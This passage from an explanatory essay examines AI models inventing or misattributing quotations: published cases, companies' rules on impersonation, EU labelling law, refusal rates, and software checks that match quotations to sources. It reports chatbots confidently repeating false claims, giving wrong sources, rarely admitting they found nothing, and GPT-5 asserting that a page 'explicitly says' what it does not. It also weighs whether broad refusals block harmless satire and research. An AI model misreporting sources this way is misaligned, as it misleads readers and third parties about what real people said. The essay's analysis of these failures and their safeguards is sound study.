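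In the one relevant example, the AI answer didn't confirm the invented quotation, though it didn't help the writer either. When the CJR writer looked for the source of the "immersive knowledge" quotation, Google's AI Overviews pointed to a speech by somebody else, which quoted the writer on a different subject.

### The quotations nobody catches

Neither the audits nor the published cases measure anyone's memory. The journalists in the EBU audit knew they were looking for errors and reported that checking a single answer could take several hours, which few ordinary users would spend. The cases show that a publication printed a false line, but not how many people read it, believed it or later remembered it. Trust probably matters more here than forgetting. The EBU report cites BBC research in which just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely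 trusted AI to summarise information accurately. People with that much trust in an assistant will probably believe its quotations from the start.

The published cases are also a biased sample. An error by someone who writes about truth or AI makes a better story than the same error in a trade newsletter, so the irony in these cases may reflect what editors find newsworthy more than who makes mistakes. Some cases also come to light by luck. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such incidents, includes a column by a fake author in the Mississippi Free Press, which suspected nothing until the author sent an invoice under a different name.

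Writers who invent a lot are also easier to catch than writers who invent a little. Suppose that 100 writers have each published one fabricated quotation and another 100 have each published 20, and that someone notices any given fabrication with a probability of 5%. These numbers are only illustrative. The chance of catching a writer with n fabrications is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

A writer who published one fabrication would have a 5% chance of being caught, and a writer who published 20 would have about a 64% chance. If 100 writers had each published one and another 100 had each published 20, about 69 would be caught, 64 of them from the second group. Anyone who studied only the caught writers would conclude that fabrication is a habit of a few careless people, and would miss 95 of the 100 writers who had published only one.

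Some invented quotations are also far less likely to attract a complaint. Swisher and Barrett are alive and easy to reach, and they disliked the words the book attributed to them. A dead author can't object, an unnamed researcher can't be identified, and a speaker who agrees with the line may leave it alone. McIntyre, for example, questioned the wording of his quotation only when a reporter asked. Readers are also most likely to accept an invented quotation that suits its speaker this well.

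## Rules that stop a model from inventing words for real people

None of the writers in the published cases seems to have asked a chatbot to make up a quotation, but other people do ask for words in a real person's voice. A comedian might want a sketch about a president, a teacher might want Abraham Lincoln to answer a class's questions, and a propagandist might want a confession that a politician never made. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published rules relevant to such requests, and the rules differ in what they allow.

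### What the companies tell their models and users

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, doesn't seem to contain a rule about invented quotations or writing as a real person (OpenAI, 2025). Several general rules apply, though, and most of them favour writing such text. Models should go along with role-play and creative work. By default they should not mislead users or third parties, but a user can switch this rule off with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writing a satirical news article asks for made-up government statistics, and the model supplies an unemployment rate. OpenAI says this isn't lying, because the user has no reason to expect the truth.

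The same reasoning would allow a made-up quotation from the finance minister, but it applies only to the user, who knows the line is false. People who read the article later may believe the minister said it.

OpenAI leaves most deception to its separate usage policies, because a model can't easily judge what people will do with a text. Models should refuse when users reveal an illicit purpose, but when the purpose is unclear they should usually assume good intentions and not ask. They must also refuse to write political messages designed to manipulate a particular person or demographic group. A model would therefore have to refuse a request for an invented quotation to frighten young British voters, though using the same quotation in an article for the general public would not break this rule.

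OpenAI is stricter about other kinds of forgery. In one of its examples, a model declines to help copy a doctor's signature, and models that speak aloud must keep to a preset voice. A fake recording of a politician should therefore be harder to obtain than a fake transcript, although participants in Groh and colleagues' study were much better at telling real from fake in audio than in transcripts.

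The usage policies restrict impersonation. ConductAtlas, a service that archives and analyses companies' terms, records a clause on impersonation and deceptive AI identities. In a separate analysis, it notes that the policy doesn't fully specify how to tell a permitted persona from a forbidden impersonation of a real person, so someone has to judge each case.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice since October 2025. The summaries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mostly concern teenagers and don't mention quotations or impersonation. The August 2026 revision also clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which could help when someone asks why a politician said something they never said.

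The most direct rule is in the main system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude apps, which are the instructions the model receives before a conversation begins. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, Claude "avoids writing persuasive content that attributes fictional quotes to real public figures". Claude will write about fictional characters but avoids content involving real, named public figures. This presumably means creative content, since a ban on all content would rule out biographies.

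The blogger jsynowiec, in *Evolution of Claude system prompts*, found that the wording of the rules on public figures had stabilized by early 2026. The rules don't cover an invented quotation from a local head teacher, who is not a public figure. They probably don't apply to products that other developers build on Claude either, because those developers write their own system prompts. Anthropic may also have relevant rules that it hasn't published. Willison points out that the published prompt omits some of the instructions Claude receives, including guidelines on web search and citation.

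Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which applies to users and not to the model, forbids impersonating anyone, living or dead, "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". Including the dead is useful because they can't complain about a false quotation. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. It looks for violations with automated systems and human reviewers, according to its help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

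### Five requests compared

None of the companies addresses all five requests in the table, so some entries are inferences from general rules.

| Request | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's published prompt | Google's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satirical article quoting a real president | Write it | Avoid it | Allowed if not meant to deceive |
| Short story, labelled as fiction, with a real politician in it | Write it | Avoid it | Allowed |
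| Abraham Lincoln answering a pupil's questions | Write it | Unclear | Allowed |
| Speech requested by the politician who will give it | Write it | Unclear | Allowed |
| Invented quotation in a persuasive article presented as real | No specific rule; refuse if the user reveals an illicit purpose or targets a group | Avoid it | Banned |

Google's rule depends on the user's purpose, which a model usually can't determine. Someone who wants to deceive can ask for a short story and copy one sentence out of it. Anthropic's rule depends mainly on whose words the user wants, which is clear from the request, so a model can apply it without guessing at motives. But it also stops novelists who don't intend to deceive anyone.

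Drafting a speech for the person who will give it is the easiest case to defend. Once a minister has delivered the speech, the words are the minister's own, and anyone who remembers them that way is right. Anthropic's wording, read literally, might still discourage drafting it. Google permits it, although a minister who claimed to have written the speech alone might break a different clause, which forbids deceptively presenting AI text as solely human work.

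### The argument for refusing

The argument that models should refuse to invent words for real people depends on four claims all being true. The imitation must be able to pass for the person's real words. Some readers must see it without a label, or forget the label they saw. The resulting false attributions must do more harm than the text would have done good. Finally, refusing must keep the text out of circulation.

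The claim that invented words can pass for real ones has the best experimental support. Participants in a study by Herbold and colleagues found a chatbot's answers more authentic than the speakers' own.

No experiment has measured how often invented quotations lose their labels, and nobody seems to have counted how often a line from labelled satire or fiction is repeated elsewhere as a real quotation. This is the least tested part of the argument. The published cases don't help much. The "turncoats" summary, for example, never had a clear label.

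The evidence on forgetting is better but mixed. People forgot most of the advertising labels within minutes, but a correction still seemed to help Irish voters six months later. A word like "satire" at the top of a page is probably closer to an advertising label than to a correction that explains what is false and why.

The formula for false attributions shows how the two ways of losing a label combine. Suppose that a share u of readers meet the line without its label and judge it by plausibility, so that a proportion g of them attribute it to the politician. The rest see the label and go wrong only if they forget it, which happens with probability 1 − d. Among readers who still recognise the line, the chance of a false attribution is

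u × g + (1 − u)(1 − d) × g = [1 − (1 − u)d] × g.

For a plausible line with g = 0.8, the illustrative results are:

| | Everyone sees the label (u = 0) | Half see the label (u = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Readers usually remember it (d = 0.7) | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Readers usually forget it (d = 0.3) | 0.56 | 0.68 |

Without any label, the chance would be 0.80. Judging by the advertising experiments, the bottom row is more realistic. In that row, a label prevents less than a third of the false attributions if every reader sees it, and about a seventh if half of them do.

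Whether the harm outweighs the benefit is a value judgement that depends on the request. Inventing a harsh, believable quotation from a living politician for a persuasive article is the worst case, because the politician's opponents will accept it most readily and the public gains nothing. Inventing Lincoln's answers to a class of pupils may do a little harm and some good. The argument therefore supports Anthropic's ban on invented quotations in persuasive writing much more strongly than its wider avoidance of creative writing about public figures.

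### Labels under European law

The European Union requires labels on some AI-generated text rather than requiring models to refuse to write it. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, people and organisations that use AI professionally to generate or manipulate text must disclose that it is artificial if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. McCann FitzGerald's *One Month to Go* describes the main exemption, for text that has been through human review or editorial control and for which somebody holds editorial responsibility.

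The duty to label therefore covers written quotations. A separate duty covers deepfakes, which the Act defines as images, audio or video, and allows lighter disclosure for creative works so that the label doesn't spoil them. Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed other parts of the Act, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that it left the substance of the transparency duties unchanged. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and text published before August needs no label, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes.

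Companies that supply AI systems must also mark the systems' output in a machine-readable form. According to ComplianceHub, the supplier marks the text and the publisher makes the disclosure visible, so disclosure fails if either does not do its part. The Omnibus gave the marking duty special transitional treatment, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *The deadline your compliance plan is probably missing* lists 2 December 2026 as a second Article 50 deadline. Text is hard to mark durably, and retyping a quotation is likely to remove the mark.

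The exemption would probably have covered the best-known published cases, had the law applied to them. Rosenbaum's book went through five rounds of editing, and The New York Times takes responsibility for what it prints. Editors reviewed the text in both cases but missed the invented quotations. The labeling duty falls mainly on sites that publish AI text nobody has checked, and a propagandist who runs such a site has good reason to leave the label off.

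An accurate label would also show only that AI produced the text, not which quotation was false. Such a general warning can cast doubt on real statements as well as invented ones.

### What refusal would cost and what it would miss

A broad rule blocks useful work by people who don't intend to deceive anyone. Satirists have long invented quotations for politicians, and their exaggeration helps readers recognize the invention, much as the out-of-character Pelosi videos gave viewers a clue. A fabricator would avoid such clues. Researchers also need invented words. Herbold and colleagues had a model answer in the names of 112 real people, and a test of memory for AI-written quotations would need something similar. Google's policy allows both satire and research, while the published Claude prompt states no exception for either.

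The experiments with errors in stories suggest that a pupil who interviews a chatbot playing Lincoln may well remember one of its sentences as Lincoln's. A teacher could reduce that risk by setting the invented answers beside passages from his real letters and speeches.

When OpenAI's models can't fulfil part of a request, they are supposed to explain why briefly and help with the rest. A model following that approach could invent a senator for the satirist, or summarise what the real one has said about the subject.

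Another objection is that people can get the text elsewhere. Commenting on OpenAI's limits on political persuasion, a reader of the blog thezvi argued that any real bad actor would use open-source models. *Can Humans Tell?* gives this some support, since small downloadable models fooled readers about as well as a much larger one. Fabricators can also work without a model, as the psychologists who wrote their own false stories did.

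This weakens the argument for refusal. A refusal prevents a text only if the person asking for it gives up, and the people who give up most easily are probably those who cared least. A propagandist will switch to another model within minutes, while someone who wanted a joke for a friend won't bother. Refusal may therefore stop mostly harmless requests. It could still help with careless people, such as someone who wants a punchy line from a senator for a post and hasn't thought about whether anyone will believe it. Nobody has measured how many requests come from each group.

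Refusing requests also doesn't stop a model from inventing quotations that nobody requested. Vandermeersch wanted summaries, and Rosenbaum used AI to organise his research and polish his prose, so even a perfect ban on impersonation would not have prevented their errors.

OpenAI's more ordinary rules about accuracy would have helped them more, had its models followed those rules. Models should leave out inessential details they are unsure of, and OpenAI ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one. A model that isn't sure of someone's words could describe the person's position without quoting. When editing a text, models should change only what the user asked them to change, a kind of rule that Rosenbaum's tools may have broken.

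### How often models refuse

OpenAI acknowledges in its Model Spec that its released models don't yet fully follow it, so a company's written rule is weak evidence of what its models do. *SpecEval* (2025) reports an audit of 16 models from six companies against published rules of this kind. In the main comparison, a model from each company answered prompts, and a model from the same company judged whether the answers followed the company's rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% and GPT-4.1 79%, with lower scores for GPT-4.1 on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation.

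These scores may be too high, because a model could miss the same problems as the model it is judging. They don't show which company's models behave better, since each company's models faced different rules. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026.

There doesn't seem to be a published test of how often models agree to write as a real person. The closest evidence is a by-product of Herbold and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote a competing answer for each of the panellists' 520 answers. A proper test would send current models the five requests in the table, with many different speakers, and count both how often they write a deceptive article and how often they refuse harmless satire. It would also need versions in which the user hides the purpose, because a rule is of little use if it works only when users admit they intend to deceive.

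Refusals to answer questions about the news are better documented and have almost disappeared. The Decoder reports figures from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation and tests the ten leading chatbots with false claims in the news.

| Response to a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated the claim | 18% | 35% |
| Neither (by subtraction) | 51% | 65% |

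The European Broadcasting Union's audit in mid-2025 found a refusal rate of 0.5% for ordinary news questions.

Chatbots stopped refusing to answer, but that explains only part of the rise in false answers. In 2024, they answered 69% of the time, and about 26% of those answers repeated the false claim. If they had answered the remaining questions equally well, the overall rate would have risen from 18% to 26%, which is about half the actual increase. Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024, so it wasn't refusing to answer then, yet it repeated 47% of the claims a year later. NewsGuard blames web search, which led chatbots to propaganda sites posing as news. The scores for individual chatbots are rough. Every published rate is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests each chatbot was tested on only 30 prompts.

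These figures don't show that chatbots have become more willing to impersonate people, because questions about the news are different from requests for invented words. But one of NewsGuard's questions was about what amounts to a fabricated quotation, a Russian influence operation's claim that Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact, and Perplexity cited social media posts as evidence.

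Claude was one of the six, although it had the lowest overall rate of false answers, at 10%, and Anthropic has the most direct rule against writing such quotations. That rule applies when a user asks Claude to invent the words, but here someone else had already invented them and the user only asked whether they were real.

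## Requiring a model's quotations to match a source

Checking every quotation against a document before the user sees it is a better safeguard than a rule against impersonation, which doesn't help someone who asks a chatbot what a minister said and gets a line the minister never spoke. Ordinary software can do most of the checking, but some faulty quotations would still pass.

### Why a model produces words that nobody said

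A language model learns from text which words tend to follow which. Politicians' remarks follow strong patterns, so a model can easily learn what a finance minister talking about taxes sounds like. But these patterns don't determine the exact words of a particular remark, which may appear in the training text once or not at all. If a user asks for those words, the model will probably produce a line in the right style, whether or not anyone ever said it.

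Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical version of this argument. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has learned from that text alone should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. In the proof, a model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in the simpler task of sorting true statements from false ones. Birthdays are hard to sort because nothing about a date shows whether it is a particular person's birthday. The wording of a quotation is less arbitrary, because people's views make some remarks more likely than others. This makes the model's version plausible, though not accurate.

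Companies then train their models further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undo some of this work, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, and honesty earns none. If a wrong answer cost three points, a guess with probability p of being right would earn

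p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points on average, so guessing would pay only when p was above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to change their scoring, and think that adding a few special tests for hallucination would not be enough.

Searching the web helps a lot because it puts the right text in front of the model. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models thousands of quotations and asked about the context in which each was written, but not who wrote it. GPT-5.1 named the right author for 13% of the quotations when given only the quotation, and for about 96% when the prompt also contained a short list of quotations and authors that included the right pair. When asked directly who wrote a quotation, without the list, even the best models were right 25% to 27% of the time. They did better with famous authors, and better with white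 men than with equally famous women and Black authors.

A search can still find the wrong document or nothing at all, and a model trained to guess may then guess. Even with the right document, a model normally regenerates a passage piece by piece instead of copying it, and can make a mistake at any point. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open-weight models on extracting passages from scientific articles in the prompt. The models reproduced the right passage exactly only 62% of the time. Some outputs replaced a word with a plausible alternative, and others stopped too early or ran on too long. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest large model in the experiment, was exactly right 56% of the time on clauses from contracts. The failures in both tests include passages with the right words but the wrong end point, which aren't misquotations.

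### The check, step by step

Suppose that a user asks what Justin Trudeau said about American tariffs. The software around the model could handle the quotation as follows:

1. Retrieve a document that contains his words, preferably a transcript.
2. Have the model point to a passage, and copy it from the document instead of letting the model write it out.
3. Compare everything inside quotation marks in the finished answer with the document.
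4. Confirm from the document that Trudeau is the speaker.
5. Link to the exact place in the document.
6. If any step fails, describe his position without quotation marks, or tell the user that the search found no quotation.

Developers already use the copying step. Willison credits Matt Yeung with the name "deterministic quoting" for systems that copy passages from a document unchanged. Anthropic's *Citations* documents a feature of its Claude models that divides a document into sentences, has Claude refer to the sentences it relies on, and looks up their text. In a May 2026 copy of the documentation, Anthropic guarantees that these references point to real places in the documents, but it makes no such promise about Claude's own sentences.

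That gap matters for quotations. In one of the documentation's examples, the answer contains the words "water is essential" and the cited sentence is "Water is essential for life." The difference is harmless there, but if Claude put its own version of a politician's remark in quotation marks, the reader would still see the altered quotation in the answer, even if the citation contained the correct sentence. The comparison in step 3 is therefore necessary even when the system copies its citations perfectly.

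### How strict the comparison should be

A comparison can reasonably ignore differences in capital letters or the shape of an apostrophe. Some published checks ignore far more. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which describes a system for judging how original a research paper is, uses the similarity measure

2M / T,

where M is the number of matching words and T is the total number of words in the two texts. It accepts a quotation if a confidence score built partly on such matching is above 0.6. Consider the invented sentence "We will not raise taxes on working families next year", which has ten words. Without "not" it has nine, all of which match, so the similarity is 18/19, or about 0.95. The meaning is the opposite.

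The code in *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) labels a quotation "exact" if its similarity is at least 0.8, so it can accept altered wording. It can also reject accurate quotations because it compares them with a whole passage. A 100-character sentence copied perfectly from a 1,000-character passage can score at most 200/1,100, or 0.18, so the code would label it "inaccurate". Searching the passage for the exact quotation would avoid both problems.

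Language models are bad at comparing quotations with their sources. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took genuine citations from American court opinions and legal briefs and changed some of the page numbers to point to a different page of the same case. The 14 model configurations in the test caught between 37% and 61% of the wrong pages in the court opinions. Most of these citations came with a direct quotation. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for one of them, the quoted words were absent from that page 92% of the time, which a simple text search would have shown. GPT-5 often justified its answer by claiming that the page "explicitly says" something it did not.

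Telling the models to look for the quoted words helped them catch wrong citations, but it also made them flag more correct ones. On the court opinions, the share of wrong pages GPT-5 caught rose from 56% to 69%, and the share of correct citations it flagged rose from 12% to 17%. If 10 citations in 100 were wrong, the stricter instructions would catch about seven of them instead of six, but would raise about 15 false alarms instead of 10.

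Verma also reproduces a fabricated quotation from a court filing. The filing attributed the sentence "The duty to supervise is nondelegable" to *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a real case. The opinion doesn't contain those words, although they resemble principles discussed in that series of rulings. A lawyer who only confirmed that the case existed would have missed the error.

### Which faulty quotations the check catches

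The table follows an example of each kind of faulty quotation through the check, and adds one that was already false in its source.

| Quotation | Comparing the words | Confirming the speaker | What the answer should give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: the mirror passage attributed to Kara Swisher | Caught | Not needed | No quotation found |
| Altered: Trudeau's "stupid trade war" | Caught | Not needed | "It's a very stupid thing to do." |
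| Wrong speaker: "balanced and fair", attributed to Zelensky | Missed | Caught | Svyrydenko's name |
| Paraphrase in quotation marks: Lee McIntyre on falsehood | Caught | Not needed | The idea, without quotation marks |
| False in the source: Pierre Poilievre's "turncoats" | Missed | Missed | His words from the recorded speech |

Confirming the speaker is harder than comparing the words. Berman and colleagues' lists put each author's name next to the quotation, but a news article may name a speaker once and then use "she said" for five paragraphs. A program that looks for the nearest name will sometimes choose the wrong person, so this step probably needs a model, which will also make mistakes.

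The results in the table also depend on which document the system checks. The Swisher passage fails if the system searches Swisher's own articles and interviews, but passes if it finds Rosenbaum's book. The "turncoats" line would have passed every step for the 17 days before The New York Times corrected its article, and it would still pass in a system that had saved the old version. Systems should therefore fetch the current page and prefer a transcript or recording to a news report. A remark made to one reporter by telephone may have no other public record, however. In that case, the system can at least tell the user that the Times quoted Poilievre as saying it, so the user knows that the quotation relies on the newspaper's reporting.

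### What happens when models must quote exactly

An early attempt to get more reliable wording changed only the prompt. In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) added phrases such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to questions and measured what share of each answer's 25-character strings appeared in Wikipedia. The models could not consult Wikipedia and relied only on what they had learned in training. The best phrase raised the overlap by 5% to 105%, depending on the model and the questions.

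More overlap went with fewer errors but didn't guarantee accuracy. In a sample checked by hand, 20% of the answers with the least overlap contained hallucinations, compared with 6% of those with the most. The score also doesn't measure who said something, so an invented quotation made up of common Wikipedia phrases would score well. Asking ChatGPT for a "direct quote" from Wikipedia lowered its accuracy on one set of trivia questions from 78% to 70%.

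Current models do much better when they have the document and clear instructions. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of clinical guidelines, asked them 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, and told them to follow every claim with a quotation copied from the text. A program then searched the text for each quotation, allowing for marked omissions and small differences in formatting. For 11 of the models, between 94% and 100% of the quotations passed. For the other three, which were smaller models, 66% to 79% passed.

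Telling a model to quote word for word seems to help. GPT-5.4 passed 97% of the time here, but only 47% of the time when it drafted education plans without that instruction. The tasks were very different, so the instruction can't account for the whole gap. Training also helps. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, training a model on examples that always quoted the parents exactly raised its share of exact quotations from 25% to 81%.

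A quotation can match its source exactly and still not support the claim beside it. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations in the clinical test were genuine, but they fully supported only 37% of its claims. In one case, it wrote that a pregnant patient should take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks, but the quotation recommended aspirin without mentioning when to start. The missing evidence was usually elsewhere in the text Claude had read, and a search for better quotations raised the figure to 85%. The same error with a politician's words would credit the politician with more than they said. Readers mostly remember the gist, so they could come away with a false belief about the speaker.

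Forcing a model to copy doesn't make it choose the right passage either. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) compared instructing a model to quote exactly, restricting its output to text from the document, and letting it write freely, then replacing near-quotations with the closest real passage. The table gives results for one small model, Qwen3-8B, on three sets of questions. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how much the quoted passages overlapped with the right evidence.

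| Method | General knowledge | Biomedicine | Questions from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed to quote exactly | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| Restricted to text from the document | 55 | 17 | 27 |
| Corrected afterwards | 62 | 24 | 28 |

Both stricter methods beat the instruction, but on questions outside general knowledge they found the right evidence only some of the time. With the other model, Gemma-3-12B, the instruction worked best on the biomedical questions. Larger models would presumably choose better. The models also tended to cite the earliest documents, with 82% of citations for the biomedical questions pointing to the first two of five. A reporter who pastes in five speeches could therefore get an exact quotation from the wrong one.

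Companies' own figures are more flattering but harder to interpret. When Anthropic (2025) launched its citation feature, it quoted a customer, the financial software company Endex, as saying that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" had fallen from 10% to 0%. This figure combines two problems, and the announcement doesn't explain how Endex measured them.

### The cost in unanswered questions

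A check of this kind will sometimes leave a question without the quotation the user wanted, and the clinical test gives a rough idea of how often. If the 11 stronger models had left out every claim without a genuine quotation, each would have lost between 0% and 10% of its claims. If they had left out every claim not fully supported by its quotations, each would have lost between 22% and 67%. Both losses would probably be larger for news, because the researchers wrote the clinical questions from the guidelines and knew that the answers were there.

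The loss is smaller than it seems if the model can paraphrase instead, although Eerland and Zwaan's experiments suggest that a wrong paraphrase can also do lasting harm. A user who wants to know whether Trudeau opposed the tariffs doesn't need his exact words. If the user does ask for them, the right answer is sometimes that the search found none. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a system that answers research questions only with extracted passages, and its instructions tell the model to return an empty list when a document contains nothing relevant.

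Chatbots have often failed to report that they found nothing. For CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools in February 2025. Researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

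The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best (37% wrong) and Grok 3 did worst (94%). ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers, and never declined to answer. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more answers right than the free versions, but also more wrong, because they declined less often. Only Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered. In the European broadcasters' audit a few months later, it also quoted least often and had the fewest serious problems with its quotations. That fits the idea that caution reduces errors, although Microsoft may have changed Copilot between the two tests.

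The Tow Center reversed the usual task by giving chatbots genuine excerpts and asking for the source. A careful reader also looks for the source of a suspicious quotation, and the results show the danger of asking a chatbot to find it. DeepSeek named the wrong source for 115 of the 200 excerpts, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. Companies have since replaced the models behind these tools, so the error rates are out of date, but searching for the exact words remains a sensible way to check a quotation.

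### Whether readers open the links

A link to the exact place in the source lets a reader check a quotation in seconds, but few readers seem to follow links in AI answers. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, including nearly 69,000 Google searches. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary search result 8% of the time, compared with 15% without one, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. They clicked a source inside the summary about 1% of the time. Google objected that Pew had used "a flawed methodology" and an unrepresentative set of searches, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. Pew's figures also cover searches of every kind, and people might check more often when a quotation surprises them.

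Readers who don't open links may still be influenced by them. In an experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, people asked questions and received a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. They trusted the answers more when there were citations, even when the citations were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because of what they found or because people who already had doubts were more likely to check.

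Ding and colleagues measured trust in whole answers and did not ask who had said what. Still, a link probably makes a false quotation more believable to the many readers who never open the link.

Links do more good in published work than in a chatbot's answers. If each of 300 readers has a 1% chance of opening a link, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and that reader can alert the publisher, as Iris did with the "turncoats" line. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, so the chance stays at 1%. Chatbot software therefore has to compare each quotation with its source before displaying the answer, and it should attach links only to quotations that match.
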